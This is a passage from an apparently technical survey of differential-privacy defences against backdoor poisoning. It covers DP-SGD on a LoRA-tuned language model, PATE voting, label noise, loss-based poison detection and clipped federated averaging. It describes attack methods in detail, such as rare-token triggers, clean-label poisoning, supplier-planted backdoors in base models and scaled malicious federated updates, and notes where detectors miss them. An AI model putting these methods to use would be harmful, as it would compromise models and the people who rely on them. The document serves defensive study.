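| Noise only, z = 0.01 | 0.1% | 10.2% | 95.9–97.7% |

A defender who had tuned either clipping or noise on the ordinary phrase would have thought the problem was solved. Xu and colleagues report no ε, and noise multipliers this small would give no meaningful privacy guarantee, so their method is better described as gradient shaping that uses DP-SGD's clipping and noise.

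### Fine-tuning large language models

The models in these studies, including BERT, are small by current standards. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library for checking how a defense against one risk affects others. One of its demonstrations is a backdoor test on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. Waheed et al. note that none of the earlier DP-SGD studies they reviewed included a backdoor in a large language model.

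They fine-tuned the model on 67,349 sentences from film reviews to label each as positive or negative. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. To poison a sentence, they inserted the meaningless token "cf" at a random position and gave the sentence the attacker's label. Each figure below is an average over five runs. A model trained normally on clean data was 95.76% accurate.

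| Poisoned sentences | ASR, no defense | ASR, ε = 8 | ASR, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With 67 poisoned sentences, DP-SGD reduced the backdoor's success from almost certain to rare and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. With fifty times as many, it had almost no effect. The defense failed at a lower poisoning rate than in the image experiments. Poisoning 1% of the training set gave an ASR of about 50% at ε = 1, whereas Razmi and colleagues had almost completely blocked a patch on 1% of CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Freezing the pretrained weights is evidently not enough. LoRA's added matrices change the processing inside the network, so they can learn to respond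 to a new token in a way that a classification head on fixed features cannot.

Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows the group-privacy bound. The results go in the predicted direction, but their sizes don't match the bound. At ε = 1, the bound allows a successful attack with about five records, yet an attack with 67 failed. The bound would also make ε = 1 eight times as hard to attack as ε = 8, but the two columns are nearly the same. Both models were trained with gradient clipping, so clipping, or the slower learning that comes with it, may account for most of the protection. That would support Oprea and Jagielski, but confirming it would require testing a model trained with clipping and no noise. For now, ε = 8 looks like the better choice, with almost the same protection and four to six points more accuracy.

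ONION, a simpler defense, did better than DP-SGD against the larger attacks. It uses a language model to find and delete words that make a sentence less fluent, both in the training data and in the inputs at test time. Waheed and colleagues found that it removed "cf" from every triggered input. The ASR stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% however many sentences they poisoned, and accuracy fell by about two points. At 67 poisoned sentences, ONION and DP-SGD at ε = 8 had the same accuracy, 94.2%. But ONION looks for words that don't belong, so an attacker could evade it by using a natural phrase as the trigger. The main argument for DP-SGD here is that it doesn't depend on the trigger looking odd.

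The test is a limited guide to current practice. The model chose between two labels, but most people fine-tune language models to write text or code, where a backdoor could take many more forms. The attacker also controlled only the fine-tuning data.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which the supplier of the base model plants a backdoor that later makes the customer's fine-tuned model reveal its training data. When the customer fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD, the supplier could extract far less of that data, even at the very loose privacy budget of ε = 100. The paper still calls DP far from a practical defense because it reduces performance and adds training overhead. DP-SGD probably helped because the model memorized less of the customer's data. It limits what the fine-tuning records can add to the model, but that limit does not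 apply to a backdoor already in the base weights.

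## Private voting and noisy labels instead of noisy gradients

DP-SGD limits how much each training record can affect the model's gradients. Two other kinds of private training change the labels that the final model learns from, rather than its gradients. The cat-and-dog attack works because the patched cat images are labeled "dog". If training replaces that label with a vote among several models, or sometimes swaps it at random, the model may not learn to associate the patch with "dog".

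### Teachers, votes and a student

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced the voting method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) added a check for consensus in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, and Razmi and colleagues tested this later version. It works as follows:

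1. Split the private training data into separate shards, so that each record is in only one.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each shard.
3. Show the teachers an unlabeled public image x and count the votes nⱼ(x) for each class j. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the largest count, and discard the image if the result is below a threshold T.
4. Otherwise, add fresh noise to every count and give the image the winning label, argmaxⱼ {nⱼ(x) + N(0, σ₂²)}.
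5. Train a new model, the student, on the newly labeled public images, and release only the student.

The threshold T is usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. When the teachers disagree, they are more likely to be wrong, and a single teacher is more likely to change the result, which uses more of the privacy budget.

Suppose the public image is a cat with the attacker's patch, and there are 200 teachers, a threshold of 150 and no noise. Teachers that have learned the trigger vote "dog", and nearly all the others vote "cat". The counts might look like this:

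| Teachers that learned the trigger | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Other votes | Label the student receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 160 | 34 | 6 | "cat" |
| 110 | 84 | 112 | 4 | none (discarded) |
| 170 | 28 | 171 | 1 | "dog" |

With 30 affected teachers, the attacker's label loses the vote. With 110, it would win a simple vote but fall short of the threshold, so the student never trains on the image. The attacker needs to affect about three-quarters of the teachers to reach the threshold.

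Noise can make the 30-teacher case worse for the defender. At σ₂ = 25, which Razmi and colleagues used in some tests, the 34 votes for "dog" overtake the 160 for "cat" about once in 5,000 tries. At σ₂ = 175, a high setting in their experiments, "dog" beats "cat" about 30% of the time.

PATE needs a lot of data because each teacher trains only on its own shard. In the original MNIST experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on about 240 digits each. The teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy, but their noisy vote was right 93.18% of the time, and a student trained with 100 of these labels reached 98% accuracy. Harder tasks need larger shards, and tasks with many classes probably need more teachers.

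PATE also needs public unlabeled data, and the source of that data matters for a backdoor defense because the student can learn the trigger only from patched images in the public set. Razmi and colleagues took 10,000 images from the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and treated them as public, so about 500 of them had the patch in the stronger attack. A defender with a clean public set should do better than their results suggest, but one who scrapes images from the web may not, since an attacker can post patched images there.

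### Protection without noise

Against the stronger attack, which patched half the class, PATE without any noise gave the best combination of accuracy and ASR that Razmi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Raising the threshold lowered the ASR with little loss of accuracy, while raising the noise in step 4 lowered it but drastically reduced accuracy. Even at a noise level of 175, the privacy budget was ε = 4, because the student made up to 10,000 label queries and each answer uses some of the budget. The original PATE students made 1,000 or fewer. Razmi and colleagues avoided such a low limit because it alone would have removed most of the patched images, making the comparison with other methods unfair.

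A threshold on noiseless votes gives no differential privacy, so privacy can't explain the best result. Razmi and colleagues credit the teacher-student structure. In a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks*, Razmi Marani (2023) attributes PATE's effectiveness to bagging, which means training several models on different samples of the data and combining their answers.

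The other 40,000 images are divided among 200 teachers, so each teacher's shard has 200 images, including about 20 cats. It probably helps that a teacher with so few examples learns the trigger unreliably. When some teachers vote "dog" and others "cat", the threshold discards the image. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 180 of 200 votes, so the attacker needed 90% of the teachers to agree on the wrong label. The trigger reached too many shards for limited spread to explain the result. If the split is random, about ten cats per shard are patched in the stronger attack, and almost certainly every shard has some. With the patch on 10% of the class, the average is two per shard, and only about 27 of the 200 shards have none.

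A random split spreads the attacker's images across all the teachers, while the defender wants them confined to as few as possible. PATE also allows splitting the data by source, such as one shard per hospital or per contributor. A single malicious contributor would then affect only one teacher, however many images they poisoned. However, teachers trained on very different data may agree less often on ordinary images.

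Voting without noise can also be provably robust to poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) assigns each training image to a shard using a hash function, a fixed calculation on the image, and trains one model per shard. The majority vote is the prediction. Each inserted image can affect only one model, so a large enough lead in votes guarantees that a limited number of inserted images cannot change the result. On CIFAR-10, the method certified at least half of the test images against up to nine inserted or deleted training images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the argument to backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The guarantee needs no noise or public data, but nine images is far fewer than the hundreds in real attacks, and the defender must run every model on every input.

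In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021) provide separate evidence that the privacy budget is a poor guide to actual protection. They assigned random wrong labels to 1,000 training images and measured ε from how well an attacker could guess those labels from the finished model, much as Jagielski and colleagues did for clipping. On CIFAR-100, a version of PATE had a formal ε of 715, too large to guarantee anything, but a measured ε of 0.4 to 1.0. ALIBI, a label-noise method, had a formal ε of 6.3 and a measured ε of 2.8 to 3.5 at similar accuracy. PATE's voting therefore kept the wrong labels out of the model much better than ALIBI did, although the formal values suggested the opposite. The wrong labels had no shared trigger, so the results are more relevant to isolated mislabeled images than to backdoors.

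### Noise on the labels

Label DP protects only the labels. This suits advertising, for example, where a network may know which user saw which advertisement, but only the advertiser knows whether the user bought anything. The guarantee has the same form as in ordinary DP, except that two datasets are adjacent if they differ in the label of one record. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) developed a way to train neural networks under this definition in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*.

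They start from randomized response, an old survey technique. With K classes, it keeps the true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 1 with ten classes, only 23% of labels survive. This alone does little to separate a backdoor from the real task. Of 1,000 patched cats labeled "dog", about 232 keep that label and about 85 move to each other class, so "dog" is still the most common label for the patch. The noise weakens the link between ordinary cats and "cat" just as much.

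LP-2ST, the two-stage version that Razmi and colleagues tested, uses the noise more selectively. It trains a first model on part of the data with plain randomized response. For each remaining image, this model estimates the probability of every class, and the algorithm then randomizes the label among only the k likeliest classes. It chooses k to maximize

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) × (sum of the k largest probabilities),

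which is the chance of keeping a correct label if the estimates are right. A second model trains on all the randomized labels.

Suppose an attacker adds the trigger patch to an image of a cat and labels it "dog", and ε = 1. If the first model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 4%, the formula gives 0.90 for k = 1 and 0.69 for k = 2, so the algorithm picks k = 1 and labels the image "cat" regardless of the attacker's label. But if the first model has partly learned the trigger and gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 45%, the algorithm picks k = 2 and keeps the label "dog" 73% of the time. The defense therefore depends on the first model not having learned the trigger well.

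This may explain a result that surprised Razmi and colleagues. They sharpened the first model's probabilities with a low temperature, which exaggerates the differences between classes, and both accuracy and resistance to the backdoor improved. At 0.1, the temperature they chose for CIFAR-10, the 50–45 split becomes about 74–26. The formula then slightly favors k = 1, and the label becomes "cat". They give a similar explanation, that patched images still look like cats and sharpening makes the algorithm choose "cat" more confidently. But if the first model gave "dog" a slightly higher probability than "cat", sharpening would help the attacker.

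ALIBI, from Malek and colleagues, writes each label as a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, and adds Laplace noise with scale λ = 2/ε to every entry. It adds this noise once. At each training step it then uses Bayes' rule to combine the noisy list o with the model's current prediction p:

new probability of class c ∝ p(c) · exp(−Σₖ |oₖ − [c = k]| / λ),

where [c = k] is 1 if c and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. The model trains on these corrected probabilities instead of the recorded label. A recorded label can shift the odds between two classes by a factor of at most e^ε, about 7.4 at ε = 2. If the model thinks a patched image is 18 times as likely to be a cat as a dog, the label "dog" can't reverse that. A model that has already learned the trigger will instead confirm the attacker's label at every step.

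### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Razmi and colleagues patched 10% of the class and searched for an ε that kept the attack success rate at or below 1%. They found ε = 2 for DP-SGD and ran the same search on the other three methods. The undefended model's accuracy was 91.24%.

| Method | Largest ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 2 | 89.53% | 59 s |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
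| PATE without noise | none | 85.02% | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

The ε values for ALIBI and LP-2ST cover only the privacy of labels, so they are not comparable with the one for DP-SGD. ALIBI did slightly better than DP-SGD in less than half the time, and unlike PATE it needs no public data. PATE's lower accuracy may come partly from the 90% agreement that Razmi and colleagues required. Malek and colleagues found that requiring more than 75% hurts accuracy considerably even without noise, because the student is then trained on only the easiest images. Razmi and colleagues chose their threshold against the stronger attack, so a lower one might have been enough here. Training hundreds of teachers could be impractical for a full network instead of a small head.

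The label methods did much worse against the stronger attack. At ε = 1, LP-2ST left an ASR of 39% and lowered accuracy by 13 points to 78%. With ALIBI, accuracy and ASR fell roughly in proportion as the noise increased. Razmi and colleagues attribute this to ALIBI randomizing the labels only once, at the start, but LP-2ST also randomizes each label only once. A likelier reason is that ALIBI takes its corrections from the model it is training. Once that model has learned the trigger from 2,500 patched images, the corrections start to favor "dog". The training curves fit this explanation. At ε = 1, the error on patched images stayed above the error on clean ones under LP-2ST, while the two moved closely together under ALIBI.

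Results for both label methods also varied, so Razmi and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs. A defender who trains once could get a noticeably higher ASR than the average.

### Attacks that leave the labels correct

All of these tests used mislabeled cats. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Here, the attacker would add the patch to dogs already labeled "dog". The model may still learn that the patch indicates "dog" and label a patched cat "dog" at test time.

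Label DP does little against this attack, because its guarantee covers changed labels and the attacker has changed none. The label corrections in LP-2ST and ALIBI probably help the attacker. If the first model recognizes a patched dog, LP-2ST will keep the label "dog", and ALIBI will move its noisy label back toward "dog" for the same reason. PATE has a similar weakness if patched dogs get into the public set. The teachers agree that they are dogs, so the images pass the threshold and the student learns from them.

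Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). But in *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) built a highly effective one that required only representative examples of the target class, not the whole training set. A defender who can't rule out clean-label poison shouldn't rely on label noise alone. The guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* does cover such poison, because it applies to inserted images whatever their labels, but it holds only for a handful of images.

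## Using a privately trained model to find poisoned samples

The defenses described so far leave the poisoned data in the training set and try to limit what the model learns from it. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) instead uses DP-SGD to find the poisoned data. A defender can then remove it and train the final model without noise.

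The method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's prediction fits the recorded label. Suppose DP-SGD has kept the model from learning the patch. When it sees a patched cat that the attacker labeled "dog", it still predicts "cat", so the loss is high. An ordinary model that has learned the patch predicts "dog", and the loss is low. A defender would use this difference as follows:

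1. Train a model with DP-SGD on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Compute the model's loss on every training sample, using the label in the dataset.
3. Rank the samples from the highest loss to the lowest.
4. Choose a threshold, and inspect or delete the samples above it.
5. Train the final model on the rest.

The private model only has to rank samples well, so it can be less accurate than a model the defender would deploy. But the procedure as a whole does not protect privacy. Du and colleagues note that the detection step does not protect the data, and neither does a final model trained without DP.

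### What the theorem requires

Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much higher the private model's loss is on outliers than on ordinary data. They scale losses to lie between 0 and 1 and define an outlier as a sample on which the best possible model for the clean data has a loss at least T above the average loss, regardless of how rare the sample is. An image of a cat with a trigger patch and the label "dog" is an outlier because the best model for clean data would classify it as a cat.

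Suppose the training set contains n ordinary samples and c outliers, and the training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

expected loss on an outlier − expected loss on ordinary data ≥ T − 2 · [ξ + √(n(e^ε − 1 + δ)² · ln(2/γ) / 2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c · e^(cε) · δ].

Here ξ is the learning error, a limit on how far the private model's average loss on any sample can be from the best model's. Lowering ε shrinks the other terms in the brackets, because the outliers then have less influence on the model. But a lower ε needs more noise, which raises ξ. The outliers no longer stand out if there is so little noise that the model fits them, or so much that it fits nothing. The number of outliers, c, multiplies ε in the exponent, so a dataset with more outliers needs a smaller ε.

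A defender can't use the theorem to choose ε. T is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if the terms in the brackets add up to less than 0.5. For n = 60,000 and γ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 333ε. Even with no learning error, ε would have to be below roughly 0.0015, or about 0.0005 with 600 outliers. In the MNIST experiments of Du and colleagues, a noise scale of σ = 50 already kept the model from converging properly, yet standard accounting gives an ε of roughly 0.02 at that setting. Any noise strong enough to make the bound informative would therefore have ruined the detector. The theorem helps explain the tradeoff, but only experiments can show whether the method works.

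### Letters hidden among digits

In their first experiments, which had no backdoor, Du and colleagues mixed images of letters from the notMNIST dataset into the MNIST digits, keeping the total at 60,000. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it, and ranked the images by reconstruction error. The clipping bound was C = 1, so the noise scale σ equals the noise multiplier z used earlier.

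They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers the defender flagged. AUPR summarizes precision over all thresholds. A score of 100 means that every outlier ranks above every ordinary image, while a random ranking scores about the percentage of outliers in the data.

| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
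|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.92 | 92.12 | 84.33 | 72.16 |
| Clipping only | 99.89 | 98.3 | 83.86 | 77.8 |
| σ = 1 | 100 | 98.28 | 94.92 | 81.87 |
| σ = 5 | 99.87 | 98.51 | 96.78 | 95.25 |
| σ = 10 | 90.24 | 91.88 | 96.6 | 97.07 |
| σ = 50 | 65.94 | 70.34 | 86.58 | 88.49 |

Noise at σ = 10 raised the score from 72.16 to 97.07 with 10% letters, but lowered it from 99.92 to 90.24 with 0.1% letters. In the 0.1% case, ordinary training already found nearly all 60 letters, and heavy noise made the autoencoder worse at reconstructing both letters and unusual digits. With so few letters to find, even a few digits near the top of the ranking noticeably lower precision.

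The theorem predicts this pattern, and the noise clearly matters here, since clipping alone made little difference when letters made up 5% or 10% of the data. A defender doesn't know the share of outliers, so can't look up the best noise level. Du and colleagues suggest starting with a small amount and increasing it while the model still converges. In this experiment σ = 5 would have been a safe choice, since it came within two points of the best score at every share of letters. However, DP training took up to 80 times as long per pass through the data.

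Du and colleagues also tested the idea on logs from a distributed file system. The existing detector, DeepLog, learns which log message normally follows which and flags unlikely sequences. In its best published result, DeepLog missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms on 553,366 normal ones. With DP training at σ = 1, it missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms. At σ = 0.25 and a different threshold, it missed 123 but raised 1,040 false alarms. The training logs contained only normal sessions, so this test shows that noise can help detect new anomalies, but not that it can expose poisoned samples in the training data.

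### The backdoor test

For the backdoor test, Du and colleagues inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of some MNIST digits and raised each label by one, so a patched 3 became a "4" and a patched 9 became a "0". They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the 60,000 training images (300, 600 or 3,000 images). They trained a small image classifier, ranked the training images by loss and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on patched test digits.

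| Training | AUPR, 0.5% poison | AUPR, 1% | AUPR, 5% | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.01 | 27.02 | 14.85 | 47.85% | 97.12% | 98.1% |
| Clipping only | 91.22 | 92.11 | 95.33 | 0.23% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| σ = 0.005 | 92.64 | 94.04 | 94.76 | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.3% |
| σ = 0.01 | 92.24 | 94.03 | 93.4 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.31% |
| σ = 0.05 | 90.76 | 95.11 | 95.09 | 0.24% | 0.37% | 0.3% |
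| σ = 0.1 | 92.16 | 94.85 | 95.33 | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.39% |

The improvement in detection is large. Clean accuracy was about 99% with ordinary training and between 97.3% and 97.9% with clipping, with or without noise. In a further test at σ = 0.5 with clipping bounds C from 0.5 to 3, the AUPR stayed between 87 and 96, and the ASR stayed below 0.5%. At 5% poison, looser clipping lowered the detection AUPR from 95.62 at C = 0.5 to 89.51 at C = 3.

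Almost all of the improvement comes from clipping. At 1% poison, clipping alone raised the AUPR from 27.02 to 92.11, and the best noise level added only three more points. At 5% poison, no noise level did better than clipping alone. The noise was too weak to hide the poison. At 5% poison, a batch of 200 contains about ten poisoned images, and at σ = 0.1 their combined gradient could be up to 100 times as large as the noise in one direction. None of these settings gives a useful privacy guarantee. Du and colleagues attribute the result to differential privacy, but it better supports Oprea and Jagielski's view that clipping is responsible for the benefit.

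This backdoor may also be easier to keep out than most. The attacker's label depends on the digit, so a model has to recognize the digit and then add one, whereas in the cat-and-dog attack it can just link the patch to one class. The poisoned gradients probably reinforce each other less, so clipping would suppress them more easily.

The clipped model's ASR is already below 0.5%, so the defender could deploy it as is. The reason to filter the data is to recover the point or two of accuracy lost to clipping. That gain is small on MNIST but could be much larger on harder data, where DP-SGD has lowered some models' accuracy by more than 20 points. Du and colleagues scored the rankings but did not delete any samples and retrain, so they did not test whether filtering recovers this accuracy or keeps the backdoor out.

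### Thresholds and false alarms

Even with a good ranking, a defender has to choose a cutoff without knowing how many images are poisoned, or whether any are. Du and colleagues describe the usual practice of setting a loss threshold from the training statistics, but they chose AUPR as their metric because it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

Suppose the defender deletes the 5% of MNIST images with the highest loss, which is 3,000 images. If the attacker poisoned 3,000, a perfect ranking would remove exactly those. If the attacker poisoned 300, at least 2,700 of the deleted images would be clean, and if there was no attack, all of them would be. Deleting fewer images removes fewer clean ones but risks leaving enough poison for the backdoor to work. In the MNIST test, 300 poisoned images were enough for an ASR of almost 48% with ordinary training. If the attacker poisoned 600 images and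 the filter caught half, the retrained model could therefore still have a backdoor that works about half the time. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that some strong attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

Du and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which gives a rough idea of the number of false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. At 1% poison it was 95.23% with ordinary training, so on average about 2,800 clean images ranked above a poisoned one. With clipping alone the average was about 70, and at σ = 0.05 it was about 36. Some poisoned images will rank much lower than average, and a defender who wants to catch nearly all of them has to delete or check everything above them.

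The clean images near the top of the ranking are likely to be unusual ones, such as an odd handwriting style or an uncommon breed of cat. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) trains models under increasingly strict privacy and ranks examples by how much noise and clipping they tolerate. It does this to find well-represented examples, and rare or exceptional ones fall to the bottom. In the theoretical analysis of Zhang and colleagues, DP-SGD harms accuracy more on rare kinds of data than on common ones. Xu and Chen likewise find that private models most often misclassify samples with rare features. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their detector exploits the same effect that makes private models less accurate for underrepresented groups.

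Deleting such samples could make the final model worse on the cases where it already had few examples, and average accuracy might hardly change. Inspecting flagged samples by hand is safer, because a reviewer can see that a patched cat labeled "dog" is mislabeled and can keep a rare breed labeled "cat". This is feasible for 3,000 images but not for 5% of a dataset with a billion records, which would be 50 million records.

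Using a single threshold for the whole dataset is also a problem, because some classes have higher losses than others. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found this problem with SPECTRE, a detector that looks for unusual samples in a trained model's internal features. In their CIFAR-10 training set, 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned images had the same label. When they removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, 2,372 came from other classes, and they caught only 23.3% of the poison. Removing the same number from the affected class alone caught 80.5%. SPECTRE's scores are not designed for comparison across classes, but losses from a DP model could have a similar weakness if noise affects some classes more than others. A defender who doesn't know the target class would have to remove the same fraction of every class, including clean data from classes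 the attacker never touched.

### When a backdoor stops being an outlier

Loss ranking works only while the model has not learned the trigger. In the MNIST test, as the share of poison rose from 0.5% to 5%, the ordinary models' ASR rose from about 50% to 98% and their AUPR fell from 73.01 to 14.85. The AUPR fell because the model had learned to give most patched digits the attacker's label, so their losses were low. More poison would otherwise make a high AUPR easier to reach, since even a random ranking scores about 5 when 5% of the images are poisoned.

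Li and colleagues use this reversal for their own defense. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and trained ordinary models. In every case, the average loss on backdoor images fell much faster than on clean ones in the first few passes, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes. The loss fell faster for stronger attacks. So in ordinary training, the poisoned samples soon move from the top of the loss ranking, where Du and colleagues look for them, to the bottom.

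Deleting the images with the lowest losses doesn't work well, because some backdoor images keep a high loss, a few dozen left in the data can be enough for an attack, and many clean images also reach a low loss later in training. Li and colleagues therefore push losses back up whenever they fall below 0.5, which makes it easier to separate out the images that the model learns quickly. They set aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses and train the model to unlearn them while it continues to learn from the rest. Unlearning this 1% was enough to remove the backdoor even when the attacker had poisoned half of the data.

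DP training delays the reversal but does not prevent it. In the larger attacks tested by Razmi and colleagues and by Waheed and colleagues, models learned the trigger despite DP-SGD. Once a model learns the trigger, its losses on poisoned samples fall, and ranking by loss would probably put most of them among the least suspicious. The detector is therefore likely to fail on the same attacks that defeat DP-SGD as a direct defense. A user could not tell from the ranking alone that it had failed, because some samples always rank at the top.

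Clean-label backdoor samples are not outliers as Theorem 2 defines them. A model that hasn't learned the backdoor still labels a patched dog "dog", so the sample's loss is low with or without DP. Mislabeled samples are also harder to detect when the two classes look alike. For an ambiguous picture, a clean model often gives substantial probability to both "cat" and "dog", so relabeling only such pictures produces smaller losses than relabeling trucks as deer.

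### Later detectors

Most later detectors look for poison without DP training. Work that still combines outlier detection with DP usually treats privacy as an extra requirement. *ODIM* (2023) finds outliers with a deliberately under-fitted generative model and tests it with DP-SGD up to ε = 10. *ALTBI* (2024) runs a similar test but could not apply DP-SGD directly because its loss does not separate into one term per sample. Research on DP and poisoning has mostly turned to robustness certificates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists several papers on certificates and cites only Du and colleagues for detection.

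*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) still uses loss, but tracks it throughout training instead of using one final value. The loss curves of poisoned and clean samples overlap too much to separate directly, so the paper's method, Telltale, takes the part of each curve after convergence, converts it into a frequency spectrum and looks for clusters. It needs no clean reference data and also works on *Narcissus*, the clean-label attack that loss under a DP model would probably miss. Across all tests, it caught at least 95.52% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. At those rates, on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, it would miss up to 22 poisoned images and wrongly flag up to about 300 clean ones.

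*GradSentry* (2026) filters data for fine-tuning language models. Like DP-SGD, it computes a separate gradient for each sample, but it then scores the sample by how evenly its gradient is spread across its main directions. Poisoned samples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, and the method sets its threshold from the distribution of scores in the dataset. It is a more natural choice for fine-tuning than a detector tested only on handwritten digits, although it still has to compute and store per-sample gradients.

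A high detection score may not lead to a safe model, however. Dey and Islam retrained a model after every filtering step. They studied FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. With 3% of CIFAR-10 labels changed, it had an ASR of 99.7%. For the dog-to-cat version of the attack, they checked whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbors. The check had an AUROC of 0.546, hardly better than chance, when it used features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 when it used features from DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels. Du and colleagues use clipping and noise to keep a detector from learning the poison, but a pretrained model that isn't trained on the labels avoids that problem, at least when the poison can be detected from the labels.

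When trucks were relabeled as deer, SPECTRE stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class. A filter that compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average for its class deleted only 6%, and the retrained model had higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate (ASR). On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack remained after this filtering. Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than this filter on two of the four pairs, but the ASR after retraining was more than twice as high. Past a certain point, detecting more poisoned samples did not lower the ASR further.

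## Adding a little noise at the federated server

A defender needs the training samples to rank them by loss, but a federated server receives only client updates and often can't inspect even those. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an update leaks information about the data behind it, so federated systems use secure aggregation to hide individual updates. Even if the server could see them, it would struggle to tell malicious updates from honest ones. Each client's local model overfits to its own small, distinctive dataset, so honest updates already point in many directions.

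The server therefore needs a rule it can apply to every client without knowing which are malicious. Weak DP is a simple one, in which the server limits the length of every update and then adds a small amount of noise to the average.

### How one client can take over the average

Take a round with 30 clients that hold equal amounts of data. The shared model has parameters w, and the attacker has trained a backdoored version, w*. If the attacker sends the plain difference w* − w, averaging divides it by 30 and most of the backdoor disappears. If the attacker first multiplies the difference by 30, the averaging only undoes the multiplication:

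w + (1/30) · [30(w* − w) + sum of honest updates] = w* + (1/30) · (sum of honest updates).

Late in training, honest updates are short and partly cancel out, so the shared model ends up close to w*. Early in training, the updates are much larger, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted at this stage fade quickly. They also found that a smaller multiplier can still give high backdoor accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact number of clients.

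An enlarged update is unusually long, however, and the server can limit length without understanding anything else about the update.

### Clip, average, add noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this defense on handwriting and gave it the name "weak" differential privacy. With m clients in a round, it works like this:

1. Each client i sends its update, Δᵢ.
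2. The server clips it to a length of at most C: Δ̄ᵢ = Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖ / C).
3. The server averages the clipped updates.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) · Σᵢ Δ̄ᵢ + N(0, σ²I).

McMahan and colleagues used these same steps for client-level privacy. Only the amount of noise differs, because Sun and colleagues chose σ to stop attacks rather than to meet a privacy budget.

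After clipping, one client can move the average by at most C/m if the server gives all clients equal weight. Many federated systems instead weight clients by how much data they have. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that if a server relies on self-reported sample counts, a malicious client can claim an enormous dataset and dominate the average.

Secure aggregation complicates step 2 because the server can't see individual updates to measure them. Each client would have to prove that its update is short enough without revealing it. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an active area of research. Fenaux and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a statement without revealing the data behind it, now make norm limits efficient in practice.

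### The handwriting experiment

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with roughly 100 images each. Each writer was a client. In each round the server picked 30 clients, and each trained a small image network on its own digits for five passes. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify sevens as ones, but only sevens from certain target writers. With 30 target writers, the attacker had about 300 such images. Honest clients could also have correctly labeled sevens from these writers, which made the attack harder than in earlier studies.

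The attack's success depended heavily on the share of clients that were malicious, and it became much less effective when that share fell below 1%. Sun and colleagues compared one attacker in every round with one in every tenth round, which correspond to 3.3% and 0.33% of all clients. Adding more target writers also made the attack harder, because the model had to learn more ways of writing a seven as exceptions.

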